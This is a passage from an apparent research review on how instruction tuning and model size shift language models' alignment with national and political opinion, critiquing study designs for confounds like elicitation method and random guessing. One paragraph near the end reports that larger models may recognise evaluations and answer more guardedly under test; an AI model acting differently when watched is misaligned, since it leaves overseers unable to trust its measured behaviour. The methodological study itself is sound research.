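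The regressions also assume that entropy has the same effect in base and tuned models. If an extra unit of entropy added 10 points in base models and 20 in tuned ones, the indirect effect would be −1.1 or −2.2, depending on which value the researcher used. The effect probably varies between questions too. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that narrower answers raise scores when people agree and lower them when they don't, so the estimate of 15.60 is an average that depends on SimBench's mix of questions. With more questions on which people agree, the indirect effect could shrink or become positive.

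Hu and colleagues report a significance test for the indirect effect, but such a test can't detect these problems. Imai and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strongly an unmeasured factor would have to affect both entropy and the score to change the conclusion.

### The elicitation problem

Because SimBench uses first-token probabilities for base models and verbalized distributions for tuned ones, the method changes along with the model. The measured gain combines the two:

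measured gain = effect of tuning with first-token probabilities + effect of switching the tuned model to percentages

In a hypothetical example, a base model scores 10 from its first-token probabilities, while its tuned version scores −20 from first-token probabilities and 20 from percentages. Comparing the base model's 10 with the tuned version's 20 gives a gain of 10 points, but this combines a loss of 30 from tuning with a gain of 40 from the change of method.

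The same model can give very different distributions depending on how it is asked. In the test on travel destinations in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the same model's single choices and its written probabilities was at least 0.61. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to draw from stated distributions, its average distance from those distributions was 0.52, compared with 0.03 when they asked it to write out the percentages. On 100 questions from OpinionQA, the distance from real answers was 0.46 when GPT-4o played 100 different people and 0.22 when it estimated the percentages directly.

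How researchers elicit answers can change a model's ranking. Centaur-70B, a version of Llama 3.1 70B tuned on data from psychology experiments, came second in *BehaviorBench* when researchers sampled its answers repeatedly and last when it wrote out distributions.

Hu and colleagues defend their choice in an appendix. They tested several tuned models with both methods, and percentages gave much better scores every time. First-token probabilities often put tuned models far below the uniform baseline but worked reasonably well for base models. Using first-token probabilities for both versions would have hidden much of the tuned models' knowledge, so the researchers used the method that best suited each type of model.

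This is a good defence if the aim is to find out which version predicts people better in practice, but a weaker one if it is to find out what tuning changed. The appendix shows that tuned models do better with percentages but doesn't test base models with them. If a base model could also write accurate percentages after seeing a few worked examples, part of the gain that Hu and colleagues attribute to tuning would come from having the model write percentages.

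The mismatch also affects the mediation analysis. The direct effect of +6.46 includes any benefit from switching to percentages. The 0.11 fall in entropy comes from comparing first-token probabilities with written percentages, and it would probably be larger if the researchers had used first-token probabilities for both versions. For the same reason, the entropy at which tuning stops helping could be quite different from 0.8 with another method.

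The change of task may instead lower small models' scores. The tuned Qwen2.5 3B scored 21 points below its base, while the tuned 72B scored 14 points above. Estimating percentages for a whole group is harder than choosing a letter, so the 3B model's drop may partly reflect the harder task.

Using one method for both versions removes the mismatch. Ryan and colleagues did this by reading answer probabilities at every stage of tuning. A change of method therefore can't explain the differences they found, but tuning also narrows a model's probabilities, which could still affect the comparison. A stronger design would test both versions with both methods. If the US lead over Jordan grew after tuning under both methods, the choice of method would be unlikely to explain the growth.

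Jang and colleagues also varied the amount of tuning while keeping the prompt and method fixed. They took the difference between the tuned and base models' weights and added varying amounts of it to the base weights. For Qwen2.5, the distance from the target distributions rose from 0.20 with none of the difference added to 0.46 with all of it, and to 0.52 with 125%. Researchers could use this method to measure alignment gaps at each step. A gap that grew steadily would be good evidence that tuning caused it, although each step would still change the model's instruction following, spread of answers and opinions together.

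## Which populations do models move towards during tuning?

Ryan and colleagues carried out the first broad study of how models' alignment with different countries changes at each stage of tuning. They tested nine models with 7 billion parameters: the base models Llama 2 and Mistral, four chat models built on them, and three intermediate versions that had only supervised fine-tuning. On the 245 questions with answers from all seven countries, tuning increased the models' alignment with American opinion relative to their alignment with opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. It did not significantly change the gap between their alignment with the United States and their alignment with Germany, Brazil or Australia.

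The table shows the US lead over three countries for Llama 2, in percentage points.

| US lead over | Llama 2 (base) | Llama 2 Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 | 6.0 |

The last column is a difference-in-differences, so it shows a change in opinions only if better instruction following raised both countries' scores by the same amount. All the models were closer to Nigeria than to the United States before tuning and closer to the United States afterwards. If Nigerians' answers are more evenly spread than Americans' on these questions, near-random answers could explain why the models started closer to Nigeria.

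One question helps explain the lack of change for Germany and Australia. Drinking alcohol was morally unacceptable to 16% of Americans, 14% of Germans, 10% of Australians, 69% of Nigerians and 86% of Jordanians. A model that becomes less likely to condemn drinking will move towards all three Western countries. Ryan and colleagues' results are therefore as consistent with a shift towards Western opinion in general as with a shift towards American opinion. Brazil is harder to explain this way, since 47% of Brazilians condemned drinking, about the same share as in China (42%).

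Only Llama 2 Chat learned from people's rankings. GPT-4 ranked the responses for the other three models, so human raters can't be the direct source of the shift in those three. The reward model used to train one of them, Starling, had strong national preferences, and its ranking of countries had a correlation of 0.93 with Americans' ranking in a 2017 Gallup poll. But Starling itself ranked countries much as its base model did, so the reward model's preferences barely affected it.

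Tuning by Chinese developers did not reverse the pattern either. Ryan and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen1.5 7B from Alibaba and Yi 6B from 01.AI. Relative to the United States, neither model moved closer to China, and Yi moved further away, although its developers had fine-tuned it almost entirely on Chinese text.

### Equal scores at the floor

A small gap before tuning can mean that a model treats two groups alike or that it does badly with both. In Ryan and colleagues' word-guessing test, the base models' accuracy was nearly the same for American, Indian and Nigerian English, but it was only about 5% for Llama 2 and 8% for Mistral. This is a floor effect, in which a task is so hard that every score is near the bottom of the scale and differences can't show.

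Supervised fine-tuning then raised Mistral's accuracy to roughly 37% for American, 28% for Nigerian and 23% for Indian speakers. Suppose the base model already understood each dialect this well, but carried out the task properly only 27% of the time. Its scores would have been:

American: 0.27 × 37.3 ≈ 10%

Nigerian: 0.27 × 28.3 ≈ 8%

Indian: 0.27 × 23.2 ≈ 6%

Even if tuning had not changed how well the model understood anyone, the largest difference between dialects would have been 4 points before tuning and 14 afterwards. The actual difference before tuning was about 1 point, so tuning may also have made understanding less equal. But the base models' equality was of little use to anyone, and Indian speakers were much better off with the less equal tuned model, whose accuracy for them was almost three times as high.

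The answer format can also cause a floor effect. Qwen1.5's score fell after tuning because the chat version started explaining its guesses and hit the 10-token limit. With a 100-token limit, its results were more like those of the other models, and it did best in American English. Yi is an exception to the American advantage because it gained 7.4 points in Indian English, 4.0 in American and 2.4 in Nigerian.

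A model that answers opinion questions almost at random is at the equivalent of the floor, and a gap near zero is then not evidence of neutrality. Giving the base model a few worked examples, or checking whether its answer changes when the question is reversed, would show whether it is at the floor.

### Political leaning before and after tuning

Comparisons of political leaning have the same difficulty. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had each model vote 100 times in the US presidential race between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Three of the models were available in both base and tuned versions.

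| Model | Votes for Biden, base | Votes for Biden, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 85 | 100 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 | 100 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 100 | 100 |

Mixtral's 47 votes are about what random choice would give. All 15 of the Llama base model's votes for Trump came when the prompt listed him first, so they probably reflect the order of the names more than a political preference. Qwen1.5's base version already voted for Biden every time, so the test could not detect any further shift towards him (a ceiling effect).

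Longer answers can reveal more differences. Potter and colleagues asked the same models about the two candidates' policies on 45 topics and scored how positive the wording was. The base models' wording was already more positive about Biden's policies, and tuning widened the gap from 0.127 to 0.184 for neutral questions, from 0.070 to 0.159 for questions about the policies' benefits, and from 0.012 to 0.117 for questions about their harms.

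Such a shift can take a model further from Americans as a whole. The US electorate is split fairly evenly between the parties, so a model that always votes for Biden matches it worse than Mixtral, which splits its votes about evenly. This is compatible with Ryan and colleagues' results, because a tuned model can move towards Americans relative to Jordanians on religion and morality and also, like the tuned models in Santurkar and colleagues' study, move towards Democrats relative to Republicans on American politics.

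Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, compared base and tuned models on political statements from the World Values Survey and the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz. They asked for each response in 30 ways, mostly in free text, and classified the responses as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral. For statements on each side of politics, they took the share of responses that agreed minus the share that disagreed, and combined the two:

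bias = (net agreement with right-wing statements − net agreement with left-wing statements) / 2

The scale runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). In all three families with both base and tuned versions (Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral), the tuned models were further left than the base models, which scored close to zero. However, a model that answers at random also scores zero, and so does one that agrees with everything, because its net agreement with each side is 1. The base models gave poorer answers, and their scores were unstable. For example, Llama 2 7B was moderately left-wing when the prompt asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when the prompt politely asked it to respond.

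Other evidence suggests that many base models do have a political leaning. One base model in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) chose the majority answer of very liberal Democrats over that of a contrasting group on 82% of political survey questions. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.88 between the positions in models' training data and the models' own positions on eight policy issues. Most base models already showed this relationship, and it persisted through tuning.

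The same paper suggests that tuning might add to the lean because the tuning data leans further left than the pretraining data. In the main pretraining data of OLMo 3, an open model with published training data, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1. The ratio was 6.3 to 1 in the data for supervised fine-tuning and 4.5 to 1 in the data for preference optimization. But fewer than 3% of the documents in either tuning dataset were politically engaged, and a correlation across eight issues can't show how much those documents influenced the model.

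A base model may also have preferences that it expresses weakly. *The One-Word Census* (2026) used 96 prompts that call for a one-word answer and compared models' choices with the most common answers of 105 other models. OLMo 3.1 32B gave the most common answer 23% of the time before tuning and 54% after supervised fine-tuning. But among the other models' top answers in each category, the base models tested already ranked the most common one first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. If political opinions work the same way, much of the apparent shift to the left could come from tuned models expressing more strongly the preferences their base models already had.

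*The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports the opposite change, with a tuned model closer to the centre than its base. Given 84 unfinished sentences on political subjects, the tuned model produced balanced accounts of several views. The paper suggests that the left-wing lean in earlier research may come from forcing models to choose an answer. Forced choices can't explain all of that lean, because most of Faulborn and colleagues' prompts allowed free text. But asking a model for its opinion on a statement still puts more pressure on it to take a side than asking it to finish a sentence.

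### Siding with a country and sharing its opinions

Some models also learn to take a country's side in disputes. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) described conflicts between two countries to models, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They also asked which had acted less justifiably. A model that responds to the content should name a different country each time, so they based their main results on scenarios where the two answers usually differed.

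The comparison covers seven pairs of base and tuned models. Qwen2.5 changed most. Its preference for China rose from −0.15 to +2.91 in log-odds, equivalent to choosing China about 46% of the time before tuning and 95% afterwards. In six of the seven pairs, tuning moved the model in the direction one might expect from its developer's home country. All three Western models moved against China, and every Chinese model except Yi moved towards it. Seven pairs is a small sample, and if each direction were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur 12.5% of the time.

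This is compatible with Ryan and colleagues' finding that Qwen1.5 did not move towards Chinese opinion, because the two studies used different versions of Qwen and measured different things. A model can defend China's actions in a border dispute and still answer questions about religion or family life more like an American than a Chinese person.

The size of Qwen2.5's preference also depended on the format. When the model explained its reasoning before answering, its log-odds of choosing China fell from 2.91 to 0.84, which is about a 70% chance. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that part of tuning's effect may be to make the test detect preferences the base models already had. Qwen2.5's base version put nearly all its probability on the two answer letters, so a failure to use the format can't explain its neutral score, but its answers may still not have depended on the content.

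### Changing a model's stances without losing capability

In controlled tuning, researchers can avoid relying on base models' weak answers by comparing two tuned versions of the same base. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on either WildChat or Alpaca. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, while Alpaca contains instructions and responses written by an OpenAI model. They saved the models at regular intervals and asked them 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then classified each response as supporting, neutral or opposing.

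The models' stances changed early in training, often by a large amount. On immigration, training on WildChat raised Llama 3 3B's share of neutral responses by 38 percentage points, and the share was close to its peak after 9% of the training. Training on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15. These shifts match the data. Of the relevant examples, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

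Bhatia and colleagues found no loss of performance on MMLU, HellaSwag and two other benchmarks, so their experiment comes close to changing a model's opinions while holding its capability fixed. The two versions of Llama 3 3B share a base model and have both learned to follow instructions, yet one is much more neutral on immigration than the other. The match is not exact, because WildChat supplied more than five times as many training examples as the other dataset. The two versions may also differ in how readily they hedge, which a benchmark such as MMLU doesn't measure.

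The experiment also measures stances, which are different from alignment with a population. Suppose 45% of a country's people support more immigration, and tuning raises a model's support from 40% to 55%. The model is now 10 points from the country's opinion instead of 5. To find out which populations the models moved towards, researchers would have to ask the models questions that people in those populations have also answered.

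### The role of preference optimization

Bhatia and colleagues next applied three preference optimization methods to the fine-tuned models. PPO is reinforcement learning with a reward model, DPO trains directly on ranked pairs, and SimPO is a simpler variant of DPO. They conclude that standard preference data changed the models' stances very little. The table shows the change in the share of supportive responses after training on UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset.

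| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

The conclusion fits DPO's effect on support better than it fits the climate results for PPO and SimPO. Those results are larger than the 15-point rise in support for immigration that Alpaca produced, but most of the changes are small compared with the 38-point change from WildChat.

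The researchers' explanation is that the preferred and rejected responses in these datasets usually differ in style but seldom in position. To test this, they created 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive response was preferred, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support on immigration by 53 points and SimPO by 15. PPO had no effect, probably because it penalises a model for moving away from its fine-tuned version.

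Studies of models with public checkpoints from each stage of tuning mostly find that supervised fine-tuning matters more than later stages. In *The One-Word Census*, later stages barely changed OLMo 3.1 32B's answers, and Ziaei found that supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss of spread in predictions for World Values Survey respondents. One exception is *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), in which the measured proportion of bias in OLMo 3 7B rose from 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning to 46.2% after preference optimization and 51.5% after a final round of reinforcement learning.

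One exception supports Bhatia and colleagues' explanation. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traces a preference for harmless options through two versions of OLMo. The chat version developed the preference only with preference optimization, which used data ranking chat responses. The reasoning version went through the same stages but never developed the preference, and its preference data ranked the quality of reasoning. The preference therefore seems to depend more on what the data ranks than on the training stage.

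### Tuning on a known mixture of opinions

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that controlled whose opinions a model learned. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used OpinionQA questions on which the majority answers of two American groups differ. They had 200 questions for political party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They reworded some of the questions in 25 ways and built 11 training sets for each pair of groups, varying the first group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They then tuned base versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 on each set.

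Every training set for a pair of groups teaches the same answer format with the same questions, and only the answers differ. Better instruction following should therefore affect all 11 versions of a model about equally, which makes this a stronger control for capability than comparing a base model with its tuned version. The researchers measured each version's preference by counting how often it matched each group's majority answer:

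agreement with group 1 = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

When 70% of the training examples came from group 1, a model that reproduced its training data would score 0.7. The tuned models scored higher, exaggerating the majority. They did this even when researchers used the models' full answer distributions. Recording only a model's most likely answer should cause some exaggeration, because a 70% preference then counts as a full match. The exaggeration was weaker when models reasoned before answering.

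The preference also carried over to questions that the training data did not cover. Agreement with the first group on these questions rose as its share of the data increased from about 30% to 70%, then levelled off. So a modest imbalance in the tuning data can move a model towards one group even on subjects that are not in the data.

A model's preference for one group can be hard to remove. In tests of Llama 3.1's agreement with political parties, a second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture restored equal agreement from any starting point. DPO on balanced data left the model close to where it started, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of examples from the other party to reach equal agreement. The order of tuning stages therefore affects which group a model ends up closer to, even when the final dataset is the same.

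These results come from tuning on survey answers, which ordinary tuning data rarely contains. However, Liu and colleagues also used their tuned Llama models as teachers for smaller models, including ones from other families, and the smaller models acquired the teacher's preference from training data with no explicit opinion questions.

Models from different developers may move in similar directions partly because many are tuned on responses or rankings from the same few teacher models. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was closer to liberals than to conservatives in Santurkar and colleagues' tests, generated the responses in Alpaca's training data. GPT-4 ranked the responses used to tune three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied. Researchers could test this explanation by tuning copies of one base model on the same prompts, with responses from a different teacher for each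 copy, and then measuring each copy's alignment gaps between countries.

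## Do group differences change with size within a model family?

Developers often release the same model in several sizes, so researchers can compare sizes within a family, such as Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Capability varies a great deal across these sizes while the training data and tuning stay similar, so an alignment gap that grows or shrinks with size is probably related to capability. Researchers can also compare models of equal size from different families, hoping that only the training data and tuning differ.

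### Equal size is not equal capability

The second design works only if size is a good substitute for capability, which it often isn't. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on one capability scale by combining results from 38 benchmarks. They then related capability to the amount of computation used in training:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

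Here k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the recipe. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three Llama families, because b should be constant within a family. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year (exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6), although the plausible range runs from no change to a factor of 50. This estimate is for compute rather than parameters, but compute depends on both model size and the amount of training text, so a newer model can be much more capable than an older one of the same size.

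Even within families, a step in size doesn't always bring the same gain. The estimate of k was 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. If every size in a family trained on the same amount of text, the largest and smallest models would differ in capability by:

Llama 2, 7B to 70B: 0.20 × ln(10) ≈ 0.46

Llama 3.1, 8B to 405B: 0.12 × ln(51) ≈ 0.47

A fiftyfold range of sizes in one family would then cover no more capability than a tenfold range in the other. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 estimate, but the comparison shows why researchers should measure capability at each size.

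Later training also affects capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts text, doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article by IT之家, Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch capability index.

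Within-family comparisons have a different weakness. Developers often use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, as Google did with Gemma 2. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the recent gains in the efficiency of running models to distillation. Similar opinions at every size could come from this imitation, so they would not show that capability has no effect. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their analysis, and to their knowledge the smaller Llama 3.1 models were not distilled.

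### Larger models further left

The clearest reported size trend concerns German politics. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, gave seven open models the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, an official quiz that shows German voters which parties they agree with. The models answered yes, neutral or no, in German and in English. Each answer scored 1 if it matched a party's position, 0 if it was the opposite, and 0.5 if only the model or only the party was neutral. A model's alignment with a party was its average score over all statements.

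The researchers then imagined a parliament in which each party's share of seats reflected the model's alignment with it. They placed the five parties on a line, with Die Linke at −1, the SPD at −0.5, the Greens at 0, the CDU/CSU at 0.5 and the AfD at 1. If seats are proportional to alignment, the model's score is:

score = Σ (position × alignment) / Σ alignment

All seven models were left of centre, and larger models were further left.

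| Model size | Models | Average distance left of centre |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 8 billion | 3 | 9% |
| 32 billion | 2 | 14% |
| 70 billion | 2 | 22% |

Part of this trend could come from small models answering at random. A model that tosses a coin between yes and no has an expected alignment of 0.5 with every party, whatever the party's positions. Its expected score is then exactly in the centre:

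0.5 × (−1 − 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 1) / 2.5 = 0

Choosing at random among all three answers gives nearly the same result. It slightly raises alignment with parties that are often neutral.

Guessing has a different effect here from its effect in the survey comparisons, where it favoured groups whose members were evenly divided. Each party has a single position on each statement, so guessing pulls all the alignment levels towards 0.5 and shrinks the gaps between parties. If a model guesses on a share g of the statements, its alignment with a party falls from a to:

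(1 − g) × a + 0.5 × g

When a model's alignments average about 0.5 across the five parties, guessing on a fraction g of the statements multiplies its score by 1 − g. A model that would otherwise score 22% would score 14% if it guessed on 36% of the statements and 9% if it guessed on 59%. Random answers could therefore produce the whole trend even if every model had the same underlying lean, but the small models would have to guess on more than half of the statements.

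Chance also makes individual scores uncertain. Suppose Die Linke and the SPD oppose the CDU/CSU and the AfD on every statement. Each coin toss then adds 1.5 to one side or the other, and the standard deviation of a coin-tossing model's score is:

1.5 / (2.5 × √38) ≈ 0.10

So a single random run could easily fall 9% to the left. Averaging over three models and two languages reduces this uncertainty, so the 9% average is less likely to be due to chance.

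Neutral answers also pull the score towards the centre. Simplescaling S1, one of the two 32B models, gave 21 neutral answers in German and none in English. Some of those answers may have been deliberate, but they affect the score much as guesses do.

The three size groups also differ in more than size. Both 32B models are reasoning models from developers other than Meta, so only Llama 2 and Llama 3 allow comparisons within a family. In both families, the 70B model was further left than the smaller model, which is consistent with a size effect, but these are only two pairs. Llama 3 models were on average 3 percentage points further left than Llama 2 models of similar size. Exler and colleagues treat this as an effect of release date, but Llama 3 is also the more capable family, so capability could explain this difference too.

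A study of personal values gives some support to the guessing explanation. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 models how closely replies to everyday questions resembled their own thoughts. The researchers had linked the replies to ten values, such as tradition and achievement, using ratings from people whose values they had measured. Within the model family they highlight, larger models had distinct preferences among the values, while smaller ones scored about the same on all ten.

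A model that ignored the content would get such flat results under this scoring method. Half of the prompts reversed the order of the answer options, and the researchers subtracted each model's average rating from its score on each value. A model that always chose the first option would therefore score zero on every value. Small models may also have weaker preferences. Repeating the questions with different wording would help tell the two explanations apart.

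Faulborn and colleagues found that size had little effect on political bias among open tuned models. Bias was similar in the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, and in the 7B and 40B versions of Falcon. The Llama result is only weak evidence against Exler and colleagues' trend of about 4 percentage points per doubling in size, because 7B to 13B is less than one doubling. The Falcon result is more informative because it covers about two and a half doublings, although the two studies use different scales. Faulborn and colleagues also discarded about a third of all answers because their classifier was unsure of the stance. This may have removed many of the unclear answers that would have pulled weaker models towards the centre.

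### Smaller bias when models see other answers

Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, found the opposite trend with a different task. They used a voting-advice questionnaire answered by 192 members of the Swiss parliament. For each member, they gave the model 60 political questions with that person's answers and had it predict the person's answer to one of seven other questions, such as whether innocent people have nothing to fear from state security measures.

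Bias was the average probability the model gave to "yes", minus the share of members who said "yes". The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Tuned Llama 3.1 model | Correct predictions | Average size of bias (points) | Bias divided by error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 64.1% | 28.7 | 0.80 |
| 70B | 83.9% | 9.4 | 0.58 |
| 405B | 88.8% | 5.0 | 0.45 |

Some of the fall in bias follows from the rise in accuracy. If a model gives definite answers, its bias is the share of people it wrongly predicts will say yes minus the share it wrongly predicts will say no, so a model that is wrong about 10% of people can't have a bias of more than 10 points. The last column shows how one-sided the errors are, with 1 meaning they all go in the same direction. It is approximate because the models gave probabilities rather than definite answers. Larger models made fewer errors, and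 their errors were more balanced.

One question, on whether digitalisation brings more opportunities than risks, strongly affects the 8B model's average because the model underestimated agreement by 73 points. Without that question, the average bias is 21 points for the 8B model, 11 for the 70B and 5 for the 405B, so bias still falls with size. The trend was much weaker for the base versions, whose bias was 12.8 points at 8B and 9.2 at 70B (the researchers could not test a 405B base model).

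The results for individual questions are less regular. On state security, the bias was +31.5 points at 8B, 0 at 70B and −19.8 at 405B. The 405B model was also less accurate on this question than the 70B model. Across all models and questions, higher accuracy went with smaller bias (a correlation of −0.63), but the relationship was significant for only three of the seven questions.

The two trends are compatible because weak performance affects the two scores differently. A model that can't do the task tends to look neutral in Exler and colleagues' test but can look strongly biased in Haller and colleagues' test. When asked whether a parent should stay at home full-time, about 70% of the Swiss members disagreed, and the 8B and 70B models were right 70.1% of the time, exactly the score a model would get by predicting "no" for everyone. Such a model underestimates agreement by about 30 points,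 and the two models' biases were −28.9 and −26.5. The 405B model distinguished between members much better, and its bias was 2.2.

The tasks also measure different things. Haller and colleagues asked the model to predict one person's answer from that person's other answers, while Exler and colleagues asked for the model's own view. A large model could hold a stronger default opinion and still predict other people's answers more accurately. Haller and colleagues caution that large models may be biased when they have no examples to follow.

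### Human rights in eight languages

A third study, *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026), found no clear size trend in either direction. The researchers wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right for some public benefit, for example by requiring three months of community service after education. They translated the scenarios from English into seven other languages and asked models to respond in their own words. GPT-4.1 rated each response from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

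Most models endorsed restrictions more in Chinese and Hindi than in English. The researchers compared four Qwen 3 models (8B to 235B), three Gemma 3 models (4B to 27B) and three Mistral models (12B to 123B), and found no systematic relationship between size and endorsement. They concluded that the differences between languages reflect training data or alignment procedures and are not simply artefacts of capability.

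The result counts against the simplest capability explanation. If models endorsed restrictions in Hindi only because they were too small to understand the scenarios, endorsement should fall as model size increases. But this result alone isn't enough to support the conclusion, for several reasons.

With ten models, a test can detect only a very strong trend. After allowing for a different average in each of the three families, the correlation between size and endorsement would have to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. Samway and colleagues give no estimate of the trend or its uncertainty, so a moderate effect of size remains possible.

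The models may also differ less in capability than in size. The largest Qwen model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, uses only 22 billion parameters for each token, fewer than the 32B model in the same comparison. The three Mistral models were released separately and did not share one training recipe. If any of the smaller models were distilled from a larger one, they may have inherited its judgements.

The overall level of endorsement is also a poor guide to the gap between languages. On a related set of scenarios, Qwen 3 235B scored 3.04 in English and 3.43 in Chinese, with an average of 3.27 over four languages. Suppose a weaker sibling shared these views but gave a random rating half the time. Random ratings average 3, so the sibling would score:

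English: 0.5 × 3.04 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.02

Chinese: 0.5 × 3.43 + 0.5 × 3 ≈ 3.22

Average over four languages: 0.5 × 3.27 + 0.5 × 3 ≈ 3.14

The average falls by only 0.13, which would be easy to miss, but the gap between Chinese and English halves from 0.39 to about 0.20. Poor comprehension of Chinese could instead widen the gap in small models. If both effects occurred, the gap might look the same at every size even though capability affected it in two ways.

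Finally, a difference that persists at every size may come from the machine translations, which were the same for all the models, rather than from the models themselves. In one printed example, a hurricane leaves much of the country "without power", and the Chinese version uses a word for political authority instead of electricity. A country without authority might seem to need stricter emergency measures. Samway and colleagues checked the translations by translating them back into English and comparing them with the originals, but the Chinese word can easily come back as "power", so this check could miss the error. Such an error would affect models with 8 billion and 235 billion parameters alike.

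### Designing a better comparison

A study that could settle the question would need more families, with at least four sizes in each. With five families of four, the correlation between size and the alignment gap would have to exceed about 0.50 to be significant, compared with 0.71 for Samway and colleagues' ten models. The researchers would estimate the trend within families:

gap = family average + slope × (capability − family's average capability) + error

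This equation uses measured capability instead of size, for the reasons that Ho and colleagues' results suggest. For questions in several languages, the researchers would also need a separate measure of prompt-language proficiency at each size. In all cases, they need to report a confidence interval for the slope, because a flat trend is informative only if the interval excludes effects large enough to matter.

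The models in each family should share their pretraining data and tuning recipe, and none should be distilled from another. Few commercial families meet these conditions, so researchers could start from base models built for research, such as the 85 that Ziems and colleagues used to study scaling, and tune every size on the same examples. Testing the base versions too would show whether a size trend existed before tuning.

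The researchers should also compare sizes using only the questions that every model answers consistently when the wording and the order of the options change. If Exler and colleagues' trend comes from guessing, small and large models should lean equally far left on those questions. If the small models still lean less far left, their opinions probably differ from those of the large models. The study should measure default opinions and prediction on request, since the German and Swiss results suggest that the two can move in opposite directions as models grow.

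Larger models may also be better at recognising when they are being tested. According to IT之家, Kaplan reports that automated scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, a small Claude model, to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. He warns that growing awareness of being evaluated makes this trend harder to interpret. A large model that recognises a political questionnaire might give more guarded answers than in ordinary use. Researchers could check for this by placing some of the same issues in everyday requests, such as for help with a letter to a newspaper, and comparing the trend across sizes in both settings.

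## Do gaps remain in models that can predict a group's answers?

Because two models are rarely equal in capability, a researcher can instead ask one model the same questions twice, once without naming a group and once asking it to predict how a particular group would answer. If the model predicts Egyptians' answers well but its default answers are far from them, ignorance of Egypt can't explain the difference.

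The two results also show how much closer the model could have come. Wasserstein distances obey the triangle inequality:

distance(default, prediction) ≥ distance(default, group) − distance(prediction, group)

If the model's default answers are 0.20 away from Egyptians' answers and its predictions of those answers are 0.05 away, its default answers must be at least 0.15 away from its predictions. The model could have come 0.15 closer to Egyptians' answers by giving its predictions instead.

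A model that predicts a group's answers accurately has the relevant information about that group, but one that predicts poorly may have it too if the prompt failed to elicit it. This control also doesn't explain why a model's default answers differ from the group's. Tuning may have shifted those answers toward other opinions, or the model may answer as a particular population would when the prompt names none.

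### GPT-5 and 66 countries

Liu and colleagues tested both conditions in their 2025 paper on global opinion. They chose 144 questions from the World Values Survey, leaving out those about facts, personal experience or the respondent's own country. Models saw five examples of the answer format, filled in with random percentages, and then wrote a percentage for each option. GPT-5 had the highest average alignment of the eight models, at 0.862.

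All the models matched some countries much better than others. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 with the United States and 0.895 with Chile, but only 0.788 with Myanmar and 0.786 with Egypt. The other models also scored high with the first two countries and low with the last two.

Some countries are easier to match because their people answer much as the rest of the world does. Liu and colleagues therefore treated the average human distribution as if it were another model and compared its scores with the real models' scores:

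relative alignment = model's score with a country − average distribution's score with that country

For example, suppose 40% of people in country A, 50% in B and 90% in C answer yes to a question. The average is 60%. A model that answers yes 60% of the time is 0.2 from A, 0.1 from B and 0.3 from C, so it looks most aligned with B. But its relative alignment with all three is zero, because the average distribution is as far from each country as the model is.

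By this standard, DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as the average distribution did, and it matched some other developed countries better. It did worse than the average distribution with most countries, including Myanmar, Egypt, Libya and Chile. Its score with Chile was high, at 0.895, but the average distribution's was higher, so the score is not evidence of a lean towards Chilean opinion.

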